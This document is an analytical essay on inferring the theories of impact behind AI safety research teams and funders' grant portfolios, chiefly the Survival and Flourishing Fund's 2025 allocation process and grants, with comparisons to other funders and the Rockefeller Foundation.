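1. **Choose a date and a decision.** "Why did the team start this project in March?" is easier to answer than "What is the team's theory?"
2. **Collect texts from before that date.** Useful ones include project proposals, requests for computing power, job advertisements, planning notes and the introductions to papers. Later texts go in a separate file.
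3. **List past decisions.** The list should cover projects that the team started, rejected and stopped, people it hired, and results it chose not to publish. A colleague then hides a few of the outcomes from the analyst.
4. **Ask each member to write alone.** They answer one question: "How is your current project supposed to make AI safer?"
5. **Interview each member about a recent decision.** The interviewer can use the critical decision method and shouldn't mention any draft theory.
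6. **Write the draft.** The analyst turns the material into if-then propositions, marks each link as stated, implied or supplied, and records who holds it.
7. **Predict the hidden decisions.** The analyst does this before anyone on the team has read the draft.
8. **Show the draft to each member separately.** The analyst keeps the original wording beside any corrections.

Some questions suit research teams particularly well:

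- "Suppose the project succeeds completely. Who does something differently the following week?"
- "What result would make you stop?"
- "If another company published the same work tomorrow, what would you do instead?"
- "What has to be true of future models for this to matter?"
- "Would your employer still pay for this if it had no effect on safety?"

The first question tests whether anyone will look at the results and act on them. If an interpretability researcher can't name a person who would use the results, the evaluator should keep that link marked as supplied, however obvious it seems. The question about another company shows whether the researcher wants the problem solved or wants to be the one who solves it. The question about future models may have several answers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, an earlier company statement, considers scenarios in which making AI safe is anywhere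 from easy to extremely difficult, and a researcher may have a different theory for each.

The draft would be in doubt if it predicted the hidden decisions no better than a simple rival explanation, such as "the team works on whatever it can publish soonest". It would also be weaker if most members wrote down a different route to safety, or if the team carried on as before after an essential link had failed.

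Suppose that, according to the draft, the members of an interpretability team value decomposing models mainly as a way to find misbehavior. They should then switch when a better way appears. If they keep decomposing models even then, they probably value understanding for its own sake or expect benefits that are missing from the draft. Anthropic's turn to tools that translate activations into text fits this prediction, but a new team leader or pressure for quick results could also explain it.

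The draft should list commercial motives separately, because the same research can serve both safety and sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that being unable to see inside models is a legal obstacle to using them in mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. A company might therefore fund interpretability even if it had no concern about deception. Documents for investors may contain clearer evidence of this motive than research papers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public. An evaluator could search it for what the company expects to earn from explaining its models.

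A team's decisions are most informative when safety and profit favor different choices. An interpretability team with one spare engineer might have to choose between a tool that explains loan decisions to a bank and one that reveals when a model is hiding something from its testers. The second tool could delay a product, so if the team repeatedly chooses it, commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. If the team chooses the bank's tool, its members may still care about safety but have little control over their budget.

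Companies won't release every planning note, so the analyst has to work from incomplete evidence. Arb Research acknowledges that using only public information left its review "off by some additional unknown factor". An employee outside the team could check dates and quotations against documents the analyst can't see. The company and the analyst should agree beforehand that the company may remove confidential details but may not reword the theory. If the company withholds the evidence for a link, the published version should mark that link as unverified.

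Plans also change quickly. Dated archives help, because they preserve what a team expected before it knew the outcome. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One entry records a February 2026 goal for finding weaknesses in the company's own safeguards, with a target date of January 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success. The company completed the goal in October. A small team could save a dated copy of its plan each time it changes, with a sentence explaining why. Without such copies, the analyst should keep the fieldwork to a few weeks, so that the first and last interviews are about the same plan.

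## Recovering the theory of impact of a grant portfolio

A funder pays for work that other people designed, so an evaluator of its grants has two kinds of theory to recover. The funder has a selection theory about what its money will achieve if it supports one applicant rather than another. Each grantee has a theory of how its work will change the world. The funder may share the grantee's theory, or may doubt it and still support the group because its people are capable or nobody else will fund them.

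Suppose a funder thinks an interpretability group has a 20 percent chance of making AI safer and an advocacy group has a 10 percent chance. Other donors are keen on interpretability, so there is only a 10 percent chance that the group's work depends on this funder's money, compared with 80 percent for the advocacy group. If success would be equally valuable in both cases, the advocacy grant has four times the expected value, since 0.1 × 0.8 is 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.1 is 0.02. An analyst who inferred from the grant that the funder thought advocacy was more likely to succeed would be wrong.

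A funder can also support rival theories in the hope that one of them is right. It can usually choose only from the proposals it receives, so its portfolio may lack work on nuclear war simply because it received no good proposals on the subject.

### How twelve people divided $34 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants totaling $34.33 million, recommended by twelve evaluators called recommenders. Each recommender drew a curve for each application, showing how much good another dollar would do as the applicant received more money. In the 2021 round, a recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.

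Tallinn drew similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much of his money he wanted each to direct. Software then simulated the spending in small steps, giving each recommender's share to the applicant that person valued most at that point. The recommenders discussed the applications and revised their curves during the process, and in 2025 Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

A recommender might have $150,000 to direct. She values the first dollar to group X at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. For group Y, the value starts at 6 points and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The software gives X $100,000 and Y $50,000, because at those amounts the next dollar to either group is worth 5 points to her. The money is split because it does less good as a group gets more of it, so she may have no doubts about either group even though the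 split looks like hedging.

If other recommenders have already given Y $175,000, another dollar for Y is worth only 2.5 points to her, so she gives all of her $150,000 to X. The published table would show that she gave Y nothing, although her opinion of Y hasn't changed.

The published table groups the recommenders into a Main Track of six people, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three, rather than showing them individually. A fourth column shows the choices of a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which the software creates by averaging everyone's curves. This synthetic recommender has its own share of the money.

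### Coding the 2025 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December, so the 2025 round is the latest available. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outsider's analysis based on grantees' websites, estimates that about $29.4 million, or 86 percent, went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The breakdown shows which problems the fund cares about, but not how it expects the grants to solve them.

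The table below codes the 17 grants over $700,000, which make up 53 percent of the money. The fund describes the purpose of every grant as "general support", sometimes for a named project, so the mechanisms in the table are based on what the organizations do.

| Problem | Mechanism | Intended user | Grantees | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people grasp the dangers of AI or press for controls | Forecasts, polls, demonstrations, journalism and lobbying | Officials, voters and the press | AI Futures Project, AI Policy Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $7.97 million |
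| Governments lack expertise on AI | Policy research and advice | Officials and legislators | RAND's technology and security center, Foundation for American Innovation, Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford China Policy Lab | $3.27 million |
| Nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe | Technical research and support for researchers | AI developers and other researchers | PIBBSS, FAR AI, ACS Research | $2.64 million |
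| Someone could make or spread a dangerous virus | Screening of DNA orders and early detection | DNA suppliers and health officials | SecureDNA, SecureBio | $2.25 million |
| People working on these problems need shared tools | Websites, a conference venue and forecasting | The field itself | Lightcone Infrastructure, Metaculus | $2.06 million |

Another analyst might code some of these differently. The AI Futures Project, for example, does research as well as publicity. Moving it to the policy row would cut the first sum to $5.9 million and raise the second to $5.3 million. Under either coding, nearly two thirds of the coded money went to groups that try to influence what governments and the public do about AI.

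The spending suggests several if-then propositions:

- If officials and voters see specific evidence that AI is dangerous, they will support stronger controls.
- If governments get advice from people who understand AI, they will choose better controls.
- If researchers outside the largest AI companies have money, they will find safety methods that the companies would miss.
- If suppliers screen DNA orders, fewer people will be able to make a dangerous virus.

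The grants at most imply each of these propositions. The analyst also has to supply a further link, that controls on AI would make a disaster less likely. All four propositions are beliefs about how the grantees' work will succeed, and the list of grants provides very little evidence about the selection theory.

### One recommender's reasons

Mowshowitz (2025), one of the Freedom Track recommenders, published his reasons in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, which reviews dozens of organizations. He wrote it after serving as a recommender for the third time. He says he sees the highest value in groups that influence AI policy in governments or companies, which fits the table. But he also gives reasons that have little to do with how grantees' work is supposed to succeed.

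He gave low priority to training new researchers, partly because he expected other recommenders to favor it. In 2024, he also gave low priority to direct support for technical research, partly because other donors could easily see its value. He warns that the most obviously good projects have probably already found money, so a donor should look for opportunities that others don't know about. If other recommenders thought like this, the sum for technical research could be small because other donors favored it, not because Tallinn or the recommenders doubted its value.

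Mowshowitz's case for the AI Futures Project, which received the largest grant, rests partly on what its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, has already done. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and gave up what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to speak about the company. Mowshowitz wants people who make large contributions to expect rewards later. This reason also rests on a causal belief, but the belief is about what the grant will encourage other people to do, and it would hold even if the project's next forecast influenced no one.

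Mowshowitz distinguishes his own theory of impact from that of one grantee, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has concluded that research is very unlikely to make AI safe in time, and now campaigns mainly for an international agreement to halt AI progress. Mowshowitz thinks donors should let MIRI pursue whatever approach it thinks best, "even when I disagree with their approach". Attributing MIRI's theory to all its funders would therefore misrepresent at least Mowshowitz.

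The fund also supported people with the opposite plan. MIRI used to fund the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who is trying to develop a theory of what intelligent agents are. After MIRI changed course, Kosoy's group, CORAL, had to find its own money. The fund gave CORAL $140,000 in the same round as MIRI's $1.6 million. MIRI's grant makes most sense if research will come too late, and CORAL's if it might not, but a funder who doesn't know which is true can reasonably make both.

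Some grants look contradictory but may fit a single theory. The Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth organization, both helped promote SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The Foundation for American Innovation generally favors fewer obstacles to technology, and its staff now includes Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz describes as perhaps the bill's most important opponent. Mowshowitz values the foundation because it can speak to Republicans in terms they accept. On that reading, the grants reflect a belief that AI policy needs support from both parties, rather than a bet on both sides of an argument.

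He published these espoused reasons after the round, and they are the reasons of one person out of twelve. He also admits that time was short and that he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

### What the amounts conceal

The track columns can mislead as a test of such reasons, because a track can combine the choices of several recommenders. Mowshowitz says he gave low priority to training, yet the Freedom Track directed $200,000 to AI Safety Camp, a training program that no other track supported. That money may have come from one of the other two Freedom recommenders, in which case it doesn't contradict his account.

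The track names are even less reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the Freedom Track as a search for ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to strengthen human freedom with AI. It had planned to give that track $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but the track's recommenders directed $13.99 million. Applications that aimed at freedom, including those that also aimed at fairness, received only $11.82 million from all tracks combined, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom recommenders' money must have gone to applicants who had not listed freedom among their aims.

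Tallinn's decision to defer so much to these recommenders is probably the best evidence of his own selection theory, since he set the curves that determined how much money each recommender would direct. He may have trusted their judgment more, or preferred the projects they had found. Mowshowitz says Tallinn created the fund largely to avoid making donation decisions himself, so that he could talk to people without their trying to raise money from him.

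Zeros and small sums are especially hard to interpret. The Main Track gave MIRI $46,000, compared with $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. But the six Main Track recommenders included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both help to run MIRI. In 2021, recommenders could not fund organizations in which they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, the sum was small partly because two of the six recommenders could not fund MIRI.

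Large sums can also be misleading, because $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if a group raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted this condition got a boost in the calculation. Mowshowitz says quirks in the matching led him to give the Effective Institutions Project less than he would have liked in hindsight. For some groups, an earlier "speculation grant" approved by separate advisers was larger than the recommendation and replaced it. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 this way, although the recommendation was $85,000.

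A large sum in the Synthetic Mean column is more informative than a small one. FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the averaged curves and only $243,000 from all the real recommenders. It seems to have had broad support but few strong backers with money left to give. MIRI got nothing from the averaged curves, but the Freedom Track had already given it so much that another dollar may have seemed more useful elsewhere. The zero therefore doesn't show that the average recommender disliked MIRI.

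### Funders that give reasons in advance

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund launched in 2025, gives an evaluator much more material. Its research agenda is organized by field, including computational complexity theory, interpretability and cognitive science, and explains which problems in AI alignment each field could help to solve. The evaluator can sort the fund's awards under the same headings, then look for fields that the agenda argues for but that received no awards, and for awards that the agenda doesn't explain. If a field had a strong stated case but few awards, the evaluator could ask whether the fund's priorities had changed or the proposals had been weak.

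Some funders set out a whole causal chain. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth about $10 million, argues that AI is more likely to be safe if more democratic countries shape its development. It seeks projects that help countries other than the United States and China recognize the stakes, build leverage, and use that leverage to make AI safer. If the foundation believes this theory, it should care about every step, since leverage that nobody uses for safety won't help. A portfolio made up almost entirely of reports on the stakes would suggest that the foundation acts on a different theory, or that too few applicants knew how to build leverage.

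The timing makes this a good case for prediction. Applications closed on October 23, 2026, and the foundation expected to reach final decisions within eight weeks. In early December, an analyst could list the kinds of project the stated theory favors, then later compare the list with the awards. Making the list before seeing the awards would keep the analyst from fitting the theory to them.

Reasons given in advance can still be incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) proposes that some skills, such as detecting attacks, help defenders more than attackers, and asks whether researchers can train a model to improve mainly in those. This is clear enough to test, but the grants are up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service. Credits are of little use to a researcher who needs a salary or wants to lobby a parliament, so the awards will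 favor experiments on models whatever the company believes about policy. The company may also hope to attract customers.

A call for proposals shapes what people propose. Applicants read the funder's stated reasons and describe their work in the same terms, so a close match between those reasons and the awards is weaker evidence than it appears. The evaluator should compare those reasons with what grantees did with the money, not just with the titles of their projects.

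### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Historians have had much fuller records for an older research funder, the Rockefeller Foundation. The mathematician Warren Weaver took charge of its natural sciences program in 1932 and steered its grants toward the use of physics and chemistry in biology. In the foundation's report for 1938, he called this field "molecular biology". Some of the scientists he supported became leaders of the discipline that now has that name, but their success does not by itself show that he had a theory that foresaw it.

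Robert Kohler (1976), Pnina Abir-Am (1982) and Lily Kay (1993) used the foundation's archives, including internal papers that never appeared in its annual reports, to work out what the program was for. They reached different conclusions. Kohler portrayed Weaver as an active manager of science. Abir-Am argued that the foundation mainly promoted the transfer of physical techniques into biology, and questioned how much credit it deserved for the new discipline. Kay connected the program to a wider hope among the foundation's leaders that science would help control human behavior.

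Some of these theories are compatible. Weaver could have promoted new instruments for scientific reasons while the trustees approved the money for social ones. The disagreement shows that good records rule out some answers but don't guarantee a single one.

Abir-Am (1988) also studied a proposal that the foundation turned down, which a list of grants would not show. The biochemist Joseph Needham and his colleagues wanted an institute in Cambridge that would use physics, chemistry and mathematics to study how living things take shape. If Weaver simply wanted more physical science in biology, he should have welcomed the plan. The refusal suggests that his theory was narrower, or that the foundation had doubts about the people or the university.

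### Rejections and other missing records

Because published grant lists omit rejected proposals, outsiders tend to mistake the kinds of work applicants often propose for the kinds the funder prefers. Suppose a fund approves 40 of 100 applications from advocacy groups and 9 of 12 from interpretability groups. The fund accepted 75 percent of the interpretability groups and only 40 percent of the advocacy groups, but an outsider who sees only the grants would conclude that it prefers advocacy.

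Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can fail at two stages. They first need a speculation grant to be sure that the recommenders will consider them, and they may then be considered but receive no money. The fund says more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, but that figure excludes applications that were never evaluated. The list of grants doesn't show how many applicants failed at either stage.

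The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows some of the near misses. The fund simulated how it would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. With $5 million more, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000, although it got nothing in the actual round. Mowshowitz writes that he didn't look closely at this group for logistical reasons, so it may have missed out at least partly because he ran out of time.

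METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received $548,000 in the round, less than many lobbying groups. In the simulation, it would have received another $1.21 million if the fund had had $15 million more, the largest increase on the list. The recommenders evidently thought METR could put much more money to good use. The list leaves out small sums and applicants who would have received none of the extra $15 million.

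Reviewers' disagreements would help too, but the fund publishes only the strongest ones. It puts one asterisk beside a grant if a recommender wants to disown it publicly, and two if at least two do. Only two of the 88 grants have any asterisks. Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, received $667,000 despite having two. Its grant shows that the fund can override strong opposition when someone else is enthusiastic, but the asterisks don't explain the objections.

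Non-renewals and changes in the size of a grant can show that funders changed their minds, provided the same people made both decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three Main Track recommenders, none of whom was among those named in 2025. A group that lost its Main Track money between the two rounds may therefore just have been evaluated by different people. The Freedom Track allows a better comparison, because Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served on it in both years.

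Renewals can also hide changes. A fund that supported MIRI first for its research and later for its campaigning would list the same grantee both times. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports an impression that SFF once supported a wider range of causes, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, but also that many earlier grantees have since moved into AI. Part of the shift in the portfolio may therefore come from grantees changing their work.

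The most useful record would be each recommender's curves for every applicant, before and after discussion. They would show whether a zero meant "this group would waste the money" or "someone else has already paid", and which arguments changed people's minds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows recommenders to publish their own curves if they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues. An evaluator could therefore ask each recommender for them, though those who agree may be the ones most comfortable with their choices.

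Funders that can't publish so much could release totals. *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests that a funder score every application on the reasons it did well or badly, then publish statistics. An evaluator could learn from these how many applicants failed because reviewers doubted their plan, and how many because reviewers doubted their ability to carry it out. It is mainly the rejections over plans that are evidence about theories of impact.

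Some insiders already have better records. Lightcone Commons, a platform that grew out of the same grant-making software, lets prospective funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money. Its evaluators can also recommend organizations that never applied. Grants to these organizations are particularly good evidence, because the evaluator had to think of the project without being prompted by a proposal.

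### When there is no single theory

An evaluator should conclude that a portfolio has no single theory when several theories predict its grants clearly better than any shared one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably meets this standard. It says its process generally favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Thirty of the 88 grants got all their money from a single track. That figure exaggerates the disagreement between tracks, since a track may give nothing to a group it likes if another has already given enough, but the fund's account of its rules also suggests disagreement.

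The evaluator should then report a theory for each identifiable recommender, and a separate one for Tallinn. His might be "If capable people with different views each fund what excites them most, they will find better projects than a committee that has to agree." This theory is about how to select projects and contains no claims about AI.

Having several theories makes sense when nobody knows which is right and the projects don't interfere with each other. If MIRI's campaign fails, that doesn't harm Kosoy's mathematics. It also makes sense when each additional dollar does less good than the last, as in the recommender's split between X and Y. A fixed division of money between causes is harder to defend on these grounds. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, argues that such divisions can become outdated as the value of giving more to particular projects changes, and prefers to compare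 projects across causes.

Diversification becomes a fault when grants unintentionally cancel each other out, such as when a fund pays one group to promote a bill and another to defeat it. There is also a fault if nobody can say why the fund made a particular grant, or what result would count against it. Diversification is supposed to let a funder learn which bets were good, which requires a written record of what each bet was.

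In a few years, evaluators could test Tallinn's apparent selection theory this way by comparing grants that depended on one track's enthusiasm, such as those to MIRI and PIBBSS, with grants that depended on broad approval, such as the one to FAR AI. They would have to judge the results without knowing which grants belonged to which group, and allow for the different kinds of work. If the enthusiasts' choices had produced both the greatest successes and the most failures, Tallinn would still have to decide whether the successes justified the failures.
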